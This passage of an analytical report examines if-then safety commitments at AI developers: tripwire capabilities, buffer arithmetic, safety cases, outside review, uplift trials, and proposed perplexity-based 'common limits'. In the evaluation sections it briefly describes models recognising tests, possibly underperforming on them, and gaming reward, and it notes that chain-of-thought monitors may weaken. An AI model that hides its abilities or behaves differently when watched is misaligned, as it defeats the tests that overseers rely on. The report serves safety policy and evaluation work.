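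The "then" part has two mitigations, one to keep users from getting the advice and one to keep terrorists from getting the weights. Both are needed. Secure storage does not help if the public product gives the advice, and users can often "jailbreak" a model (get it to break its rules through certain patterns of dialogue). Someone who steals the weights can also train the refusals away. A developer that publishes its weights can implement neither mitigation. Karnofsky still treats a ban on open release as unsettled, because open models have large benefits.

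If either mitigation is missing, Karnofsky's default is that the developer should not even store the model. METR asked for slightly less in 2023. It said a developer without adequate security should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with the capability until its security is good enough. Deleting the model protects better against theft, but a company is less likely to keep a promise to destroy something it spent a fortune on.

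The table shows all nine parts for this example. Karnofsky discusses most of them, and this report fills in some details for illustration.

| Part | In the weapons-adviser example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice with an expert-level adviser makes a weapon that used to require an expert | The tripwire may mark a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one |
| Tripwire capability | Advice that gives the novice more than a 10% chance | The company decides what is dangerous after it has built the model |
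| Capability evaluation | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty | Nobody learns that the condition has come true |
| Buffer | The company acts when novices can do most of the hard steps | The model passes the tripwire between two tests |
| Required mitigations | Users cannot get the advice, and terrorists cannot get the weights | Any safeguard will do, however weak |
| Default action | No deployment and no storage | Missing safeguards have no consequence |
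| Decision-maker | A named officer who answers to the board | The team with a product to launch interprets the results |
| Outside check | An independent auditor examines the tests and safeguards | The company can misread its own results unnoticed |
| Rule for revision | The board approves changes and publishes them with reasons | The company is stuck with a bad rule or quietly drops an inconvenient one |

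### Choosing the tripwires

Early company policies listed dangerous capabilities without explaining how the companies had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- a plausible threat model connects the capability to harm to society at large;
- keeping the risk low could require difficult mitigations;
- without those mitigations, the damage could be very high;
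- the description can guide the design of the hardest practical tests;
- the capability might emerge relatively soon.

The criterion about difficult mitigations excludes risks that a company can remove quickly and cheaply. The company should simply install a safeguard against these as soon as they seem at all plausible.

On damage, Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He didn't put numbers on these likelihoods, but if they were 1 per cent and 10 per cent, the expected loss would be $1 billion in both cases. It would then be worth spending up to that amount to remove the whole risk, counting the cost of delaying useful products. The damage estimate should also allow for society's response. A model that is very good at fraud might cause a wave of losses, but banks would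 then improve their detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the total became catastrophic.

The criterion about tests introduces what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that researchers could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, this might be guiding an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the tripwire capability, since a controlled test is easier than the real world. But researchers would have no practical test left to show this, so the developer should act as if the model may well have the capability. Researchers can also work backwards from a limit eval to simpler tests. For example, a model that cannot answer basic laboratory questions will not get an amateur through the whole task.

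Karnofsky applied the criteria to six candidates.

| Tripwire capability | Possible damage | What the mitigations involve |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Stopping determined users and terrorists |
| Raising modest state weapons programmes to the level of top experts in 2023 | Possibly more than a natural pandemic | Stopping attackers with state support |
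| Raising a modest state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Weighing the uses for defence, then perhaps stopping attackers with state support |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Much the same |
| Greatly reducing the cost of changing people's minds or actions | Hard to quantify; includes manipulated elections | A closer review, then tight restrictions or open access |
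| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | Very wide range, because many other risks could follow quickly | Security against top spy agencies, a plan for detecting AI with dangerous goals, and international coordination |

The case is strongest for biological weapons, where past pandemics give some idea of the damage. Karnofsky concedes that further analysis might not justify costly mitigations for the two cyber capabilities. Persuasion fits the if-then form least well. If a company forbids political persuasion, people who steal the model or break the company's rules gain an advantage, so the best response might be to let everyone use the capability. A company can't promise a particular mitigation in advance if it doesn't know whether to restrict the capability or spread it.

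The last criterion, that the capability might emerge soon, keeps the list short, but it conflicts with the reason for having a commitment. If a mitigation takes five years to develop, the company should start while the capability is still five years away. "Soon" should therefore be judged against the time needed to prepare.

### How large the buffer has to be

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method halves the number of operations needed for a given performance, a run with the same number of operations counts double. With a sixfold buffer, Anthropic's tests would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective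 compute.

If the dangerous level is *D*, the alarm is set at *D*/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below this point and it passes. The next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold, at 4 × *D*/6, or two thirds of *D*. That test sets off the alarm before the model is dangerous. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 8 × *D*/6, a third above *D*, when the model was already dangerous.

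In general, with a buffer *b* and a testing interval *k*, a model that just misses the alarm has its next test at *kD*/*b*. This is below *D* only if

*k* < *b*.

| Effective compute between tests | Next test after a near miss, with a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | One third of *D*, with another test at two thirds |
| 4-fold | Two thirds of *D* |
| 6-fold | Exactly at *D*, which is too late |
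| 8-fold | One third above *D* |

Tests also take time, and Anthropic wanted to continue training while it ran them. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* during a test, the rule becomes *k* × *g* < *b*. With a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, *g* has to be below 1.5. At ninefold growth a year, which Anthropic uses to illustrate normal progress, effective compute grows by that factor in about ten weeks. In a full trial of the weapons adviser, with six months for each novice, it would triple, so the developer would need a buffer of more than twelvefold or would have to stop training during the trial.

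The rule assumes that dangerous capability rises with effective compute, so that a model at two thirds of *D* is reliably less dangerous than one at *D*. This assumption would fail if ability jumped suddenly, or if better tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) made a model more capable without a large new training run. Anthropic therefore also promised to test every three months, however little effective compute had grown.

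Anthropic also had to guess where *D* was, because nobody had built a model that dangerous. If the danger began at half the expected level, the sixfold buffer would be only threefold. The next test after a near miss would then come a third above the true danger level, even if Anthropic kept to its schedule.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluations was not "mature enough" to predict confidently the precise buffer needed. The company replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's test results. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

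METR (2024) wrote that a numerical buffer requires a continuous measure of dangerous capability, which developers could also use to forecast when they will need each mitigation. A pass-or-fail test is not enough, since it cannot show how far a model is from the threshold. METR also explained that such a measure is hard to build because nobody knows exactly which abilities an AI agent would need to cause harm, and testers face legal, ethical and financial limits on how realistic they can make the tasks. Without such a measure, a company can't know whether it tests often enough, because that depends on the size of its buffer.

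### Why commit before the danger is close

The buffer also determines how much warning a developer gets. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a model at one sixth of the danger level is about ten months away from it. After a near miss, the alarm goes off at two thirds of the danger level, which leaves only about ten weeks. If progress is twice as fast, both periods halve.

Good mitigations can take longer than this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule but seven and a half months after setting it. A company that began such a project only after getting the warning might have to stop training for that whole time, or for more than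 five months if it first used up the last ten weeks of its buffer.

If a company has committed to wait until its mitigations are ready, late mitigations mean a longer pause. This is safe as long as the company keeps its word, but a long pause gives it a strong reason to break its word. Committing early lets the company predict when it will need each mitigation, so it can hire people and start the research in time. It should also set money aside. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

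Governments need even more time. An article in the newsletter Transformer warned against waiting for a model to cross a tripwire and then spending another 24 months on legislation. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, models would have 81 times as much by the time the law was ready.

People may also agree more easily before a model reaches the tripwire. Those who expect the capability soon can support the commitment because it will bring safeguards soon, and those who think the capability will never arrive can support it because they expect it to require little more than regular testing. Once a company has a model that it would have to withhold, it has much more to lose by agreeing.

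The main objection to early commitments is that they rely on guesses. Karnofsky accepts that current tests and mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He replies that many threat models call for the same measures, such as strong security for model weights, which would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of. This is a good argument for committing early to broad protections, but it doesn't justify fixing every detail. Anthropic at first promised to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into such levels.

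### Two ways to write the "then"

A commitment can require specific controls, or it can require an outcome and make the developer argue that it has achieved it. Anthropic's 2023 policy included many specific controls for ASL-3 models. The company would keep the models' inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, and use automated filters on internal as well as external use. Experts would also spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get harmful help from the model, and the required outcome was that they would fail.

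Suppose someone discovers a new jailbreak that bypasses all the weapons adviser's filters. If the rule only lists required controls, the company still complies, because it has kept its logs and its experts have worked the required hours. If the rule requires that determined actors reliably fail, the company is in breach until it fixes the problem. An outcome rule also lets the company replace an old control with a better one without changing its policy. In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its ASL-3 requirements around outcomes.

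An outcome rule needs a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form as a safety case. Its section on misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) makes eight main claims, some with several subclaims. One is that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another is that Anthropic would still be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed.

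These two claims back each other up, because hidden misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if both were wrong. If, for illustration, the chance of hidden misalignment were 2 per cent and the chance that the other defences failed were 40 per cent, the risk would be 0.8 per cent. But the report also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, and that claim has no such backup. If there were a 5 per cent chance that Anthropic had missed an important route to catastrophe, and a missed route led to catastrophe a fifth of the time, the risk would rise by another 1 per cent. More evidence for the other claims would not reduce this added risk. Critics can find such weak points because the argument is set out claim by claim, whereas a list of controls doesn't include the reasons for thinking it is complete.

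But a safety case is harder to audit than a list, and the developer writes it, so the best rule would require a short list of controls as a minimum and a safety case to show that they are enough. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this for basic chemical and biological weapons. The company promises protections at least as robust as its ASL-3 measures, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it can also make the strong argument it recommends to the industry.

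### Who decides, who checks and who may change the rule

When a test sets off the alarm, someone has to decide what the result means. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if the next level's protections were not ready, and set out what would follow:

- If the alarm had been too sensitive, the company would write new tests and revise its policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and installed its security measures.
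- If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

The three cases place very different burdens on the company, and the lightest comes from finding that its own test was too sensitive, so it matters a great deal who makes the finding. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide what the company does next. They know the models well and can act quickly, but they also have to think about the business. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

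Readings of Anthropic's threshold for automated research differed widely in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A day later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company had written a day earlier that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since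 one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But a rule that covers both what a company observes and what it expects should state which duties each one triggers.

METR could contribute to this dispute because Anthropic had given it confidential data. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions about the risk but only part of the basis for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything,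 but even an unused veto weakens a check, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the criticism.

Anthropic's policy now requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential details. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust has to approve the choice.

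A commitment also needs a way to change, since some of the guesses behind it will be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could replicate itself as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 it decided that the abilities it had described did not call for those safeguards, and made the abilities a reason for more testing instead. Anthropic published its reasoning, so outsiders can judge it. The board has to approve every change after consulting the trust, which makes it harder for a manager to weaken a rule to save a launch. But the policy lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object beforehand. A stronger rule would let the company tighten its commitments immediately but make it wait, say, 90 days before loosening them. Any exception that lets a company loosen its commitments because competitors are reckless would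 need separate conditions, since the company might want to use it at short notice.

### Risks that the form does not suit

If-then commitments work best when a recognisable capability could lead to a sudden catastrophe that preparation could prevent. Karnofsky doubts that they suit harms that build up over many smaller incidents. If AI helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of ten million people over several years, the total would be $10 billion, the lower of his two damage figures, but no single theft would be a catastrophe and many different models may have contributed. A test before release might show that a model writes convincing messages, but it could not show how criminals, customers and banks would adapt to one another over the following years.

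Some harms build up slowly, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI or a decline of trust in what they read. No particular AI ability marks the point where these harms begin, so a developer doesn't know what to test for or when to stop. The mitigation might also have to come from schools or banks rather than the developer.

For such harms, a government can put the harm itself in the "if" part. For example, if reported losses from AI-assisted fraud exceeded $1 billion in a year, banks might have to delay large transfers to new accounts. Such a rule takes effect only after people have been hurt, which would be unacceptable for a pandemic but is reasonable for fraud, because banks can repay the early victims and the reports show what protection is needed.

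## Finding out whether the condition has been met

A developer has to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon before any harm occurs, unlike with fraud, where banks can add up their losses afterwards. It can't use the most direct test, letting people try to make one, so it has to infer the answer from harmless tasks.

### From exam questions to the laboratory

Developers usually begin with quick tests and run slower ones if they are still in doubt. For a model that might advise novices on biological weapons, the tests are roughly as follows, from cheapest to most expensive.

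| Test | What happens | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers exam questions about biology | Whether it can apply what it knows |
| Practical task on a computer | The model plans an experiment or finds the errors in someone else's plan | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Expert probing | Specialists spend days trying to get harmful help from the model | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
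| Controlled trial on paper | Novices write plans with or without the model, and experts grade them | Whether the novices could carry out their plans |
| Controlled trial in a laboratory | Novices do harmless laboratory work with or without the model | Whether the help would extend to a real weapon, made in secret |

The controlled trials are uplift studies. In one that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with access to a model and some without. Researchers need the second group because, if 30 per cent of the people with the model succeed, the same share might have succeeded with a search engine. They should also assign people to the groups at random, so that the more skilled ones don't all end up in one group.

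Simple tests are much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 99 of them pass an exam on laboratory methods, as do 630 of the 900 harmless models. Harmless models can pass because a model can know the facts and still be unable to see what a beginner is doing wrong. Only one of the 271 models that fail is dangerous, so failing lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent, while passing raises it only to 13.6 per cent (99 out of 729).

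The exam loses even this value once every model passes it, dangerous or harmless, because the result then doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. The newsletter Understanding AI traces how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

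This has happened in biology, where Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Trials with people, and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic therefore looked for stronger evidence and supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. It described the results as ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

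A trial can end this way even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose researchers randomly assign 160 novices to two groups of 80. Eight people succeed with the internet alone and 13 with the model, so the model seems to multiply the success rate by about 1.6. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 0.7 to 3.7. The model may have lowered the novices' chances of success or nearly quadrupled them.

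If the trial's result carried over to the 100 attackers in the earlier worked example, a multiplier of 0.7, at the bottom of this range, would require no safeguards. A multiplier of 3.7, at the top, would require safeguards that keep the model's help from about 96 per cent of attackers. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to narrow the interval to between 1.3 and 2.0 with the same success rates.

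A larger trial would probably take longer, and newer models would be released in the meantime. A Chinese article about Anthropic's recent data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), dates Fable 5 to June 2026, Fable 5.1 to August and Opus 5.5 to September. Fable 5.2 has since followed. A six-month trial that began with Fable 5 in June would end with three newer models already in use. This delay weakens a reassuring result more than a worrying one. If the trial found that Fable 5 gave novices substantial help, its successors probably would too, but a finding that Fable 5 gave no help would be little reassurance about Fable 5.2.

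Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know too much biology for the company to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the quick tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to be clearer, but found that models could be clearly approaching a threshold while it was still quite unsure whether they had passed it.

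In 2024, Karnofsky anticipated a gap like this, but he expected it only after a model had passed the limit eval, the hardest practical test. Anthropic reached it earlier because its models passed the easy tests and the hard tests were too slow to keep up with them.

Inside the zone, a company can still protect itself by acting as if the threshold had been crossed, as Anthropic did when it installed the safeguards. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether it had crossed one weakened that case. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

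As with a red line, the outcome in the zone of ambiguity depends on the burden of proof, so an if-then commitment should be worded with inconclusive tests in mind. If tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, "safeguards if tests show that the model is dangerous" does not require safeguards, but "safeguards unless tests show that it is not" does.

### Models that do worse in the test than in use

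A test may understate what a model can do, because testers often fail to bring out its full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. The model may refuse to answer because of its safety training, or lack a tool that users will later give it. Testers may also give up too soon. If a model solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, while a user who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Testers often have only weeks before a release, but users then have months to find better methods.

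Differences in set-up can distort comparisons between companies too. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. It is therefore unclear how much of the three-point gap comes from the set-up rather than the models.

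A problem that is harder to correct is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that this had become more common, as had exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently with a customer. It could also, in principle, perform below its ability on the test.

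In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the results of automated audits of four models that had entered the later stages of training at the same time. The audits scored misaligned behaviour, and a lower score is better.

| Model | Score for misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
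| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Fable 5.2, the most capable model, did best, but it also scored highest for awareness of being tested, and Kaplan accepts that the evidence is therefore preliminary. The model may behave better everywhere, or mainly when it notices an audit. More audits of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, because the model could recognise those too.

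Testers can check their own methods by having one team train a harmless hidden skill into several models and a second team look for it. If the second team finds the skill in only half of them, a test that finds no dangerous skill in a new model deserves much less trust.

### What to do with an imperfect result

Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of the safe ones. Testing 1,000 models would give the following results.

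| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

Two out of three alarms are false, which would soon annoy the people whose products they delay. A cleared model seems fairly safe, but whether the developer should release it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Let an unneeded halt cost 1 unit and the release of a dangerous model cost 99. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, releasing it has an expected cost of 99*p*. Halting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, since the halt is wasted only if the model is safe. The two are equal when

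99*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/100.

The developer should therefore halt whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. A model that the test clears still has a 1.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss is 1.36 units from releasing it and about 0.99 from halting. The developer should wait for safeguards whether the test clears the model or flags it, so a test that catches nine out of ten dangerous models is useless for this decision unless the developer combines it with other evidence.

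That would change if the test caught 93 per cent of dangerous models instead of 90, because a cleared model's chance of being dangerous would then fall just below the 1 per cent line. Even with the 90 per cent test, the chance would be below the line if fewer than about 7.5 per cent of the models tested were dangerous. If 5 per cent were, it would be 0.65 per cent. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, so two sensible people could see the same test result, agree on how bad a wrong decision would be, and still disagree about the release.

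The developer could also run a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, only one dangerous model passes both, along with 576 safe ones. The probability that a model passing both tests is dangerous falls to 0.17 per cent, so the developer can release it. However, 36 per cent of the safe models now fail at least one test and are delayed unnecessarily.

But the mistakes may not be independent. If the ten dangerous models passed the first test because they recognised it as a test, they may well recognise the second too. The second test would then remove only safe models, leaving all ten dangerous ones among 586 cleared models, a higher share (1.7 per cent) than before. Two tests are much better than one only if they could fail for different reasons, as an exam and a laboratory trial might.

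Awareness of tests would also weaken the first test. If it halved the number of dangerous models caught, from 90 to 45, the 55 missed would make up 7.1 per cent of the cleared models.

The ratio of 99 to 1 is low for a catastrophe. If an unneeded halt cost $1 billion and a pandemic cost $1 trillion, the developer should halt at any probability above about 0.1 per cent, and even two independent clean results would not be enough. Not every model should be withheld indefinitely, because safeguards can reduce the harm and a short halt costs less than a long one. But for the worst dangers, test results will rarely be enough to show that a developer can do without safeguards.

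### Perplexity as a common limit

Each test described so far is specific to one danger and usually to one company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed a general measure that all developers could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements as a first step, even though they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better models have lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability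 of 1/4.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Pachocki's post, gives a loss (or "log-perplexity") of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent.

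The main argument for using loss is that surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction. Nobody has to guess those abilities in advance, and Pachocki concedes that "we may not be testing for them today". Loss can therefore serve as a warning of dangers that no existing test covers. It has also stayed informative while ordinary benchmarks reached their ceilings. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the initial training on text, and before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

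Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal is an if-then commitment, but its condition is a level of general ability. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The milestone matters because Pachocki expects that as loss falls, present auditing methods will work less well and models will become more aware of tests, which would make the models that most need testing the hardest to test.

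On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the safeguards requirement, since a threshold with a real test can stop a company for years. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, says the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Until the companies agree on numbers and on who judges the safeguards, Downes's complaint is hard to refute.

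### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but argued that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable. He based this on how both companies' models scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report these figures.

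| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 predicts text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, because OpenAI measured the loss before reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Kaplan, a model's loss usually indicates the minimum of its abilities but not the maximum. A low loss is therefore a sign of considerable ability, but a high loss rules out very little, whereas failing a quick exam can rule an ability out.

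Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same point over a longer period. OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful as one measure among several, which is also how Pachocki's proposal is worded.

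Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to manipulate. Companies usually want their models to score well on benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. A developer can increase the measured loss, for example by changing how a training run ends, without weakening the finished product. This costs almost nothing because customers don't buy pretraining loss. To look worse on a broad index, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it. In the discussion below *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same worry, while Davidmanheim thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. They agreed that someone who wanted to distort the figure could easily do so. Kaplan's argument is stronger unless auditors can inspect the training run itself.

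The remaining objection is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed one can teach a model to pursue reward at the expense of what its developers wanted. Kaplan cites the audit scores above as evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but this evidence is weak because the model with the best score was also the most aware of being tested. The prediction that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these scores, and it is convincing because a company that may not improve one stage of training will put its effort into the other.

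Kaplan acknowledges that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too. That may be true, but it is a hope, and Pachocki wants developers to have a successor to the present monitors before they go further.

Despite these faults, Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to ability than the amount of computing power used in training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California's law sets as its threshold.

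### Putting the companies on one scale

OpenAI's recent losses are around 0.76 and Anthropic's around 0.24, but these figures can't be used to compare how well the companies' models predict, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI's figures come from text in its own codebase. Code and ordinary prose differ in how predictable they are, so the same model would have different losses on each.

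The companies also use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One tokeniser cuts the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200.

| | Tokeniser with longer pieces | Tokeniser with shorter pieces |
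|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 150 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss per character | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the common limit were a loss of 0.7 per token, the second developer would have crossed it and the first would not, though their models are equally good. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI staff said the adjustment was not hard, and the arithmetic is simple. But the companies would still need a shared set of texts that none of their models had been trained on, because a model can partly memorize its training text and then predict it better than it would predict new text. A neutral body would have to keep those texts secret and run every model on them.

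A shared limit would work better with two measures than with one. If the companies had agreed to stop for a review when a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its capability score rose above 145, GPT-4.5 would have triggered the review by its loss and o3 by its score, but neither GPT-4o nor o1 would have. As with any pair of tests, using both measures would also lead to more unnecessary reviews.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests ways to track how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check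 the figures, including those for unreleased models. Several measures are more robust than a single number, but competitors would have to negotiate each one.

None of these measures alone shows where the limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the field, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki does not know what to expect at a loss of 0.7 either. The limit would therefore be a guess, and it would be prudent to leave a wide buffer.

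There may be little time to argue about whether the condition has been met. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier rate. However, OpenAI's test data are limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Capability scores have not accelerated to the same degree.

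## What companies did when their conditions were met

Companies have had to act on their thresholds without knowing for certain whether their models had crossed them. The best-documented decisions since 2025 are Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Most concern dangerous capabilities, but some of OpenAI's concern models that had misbehaved.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

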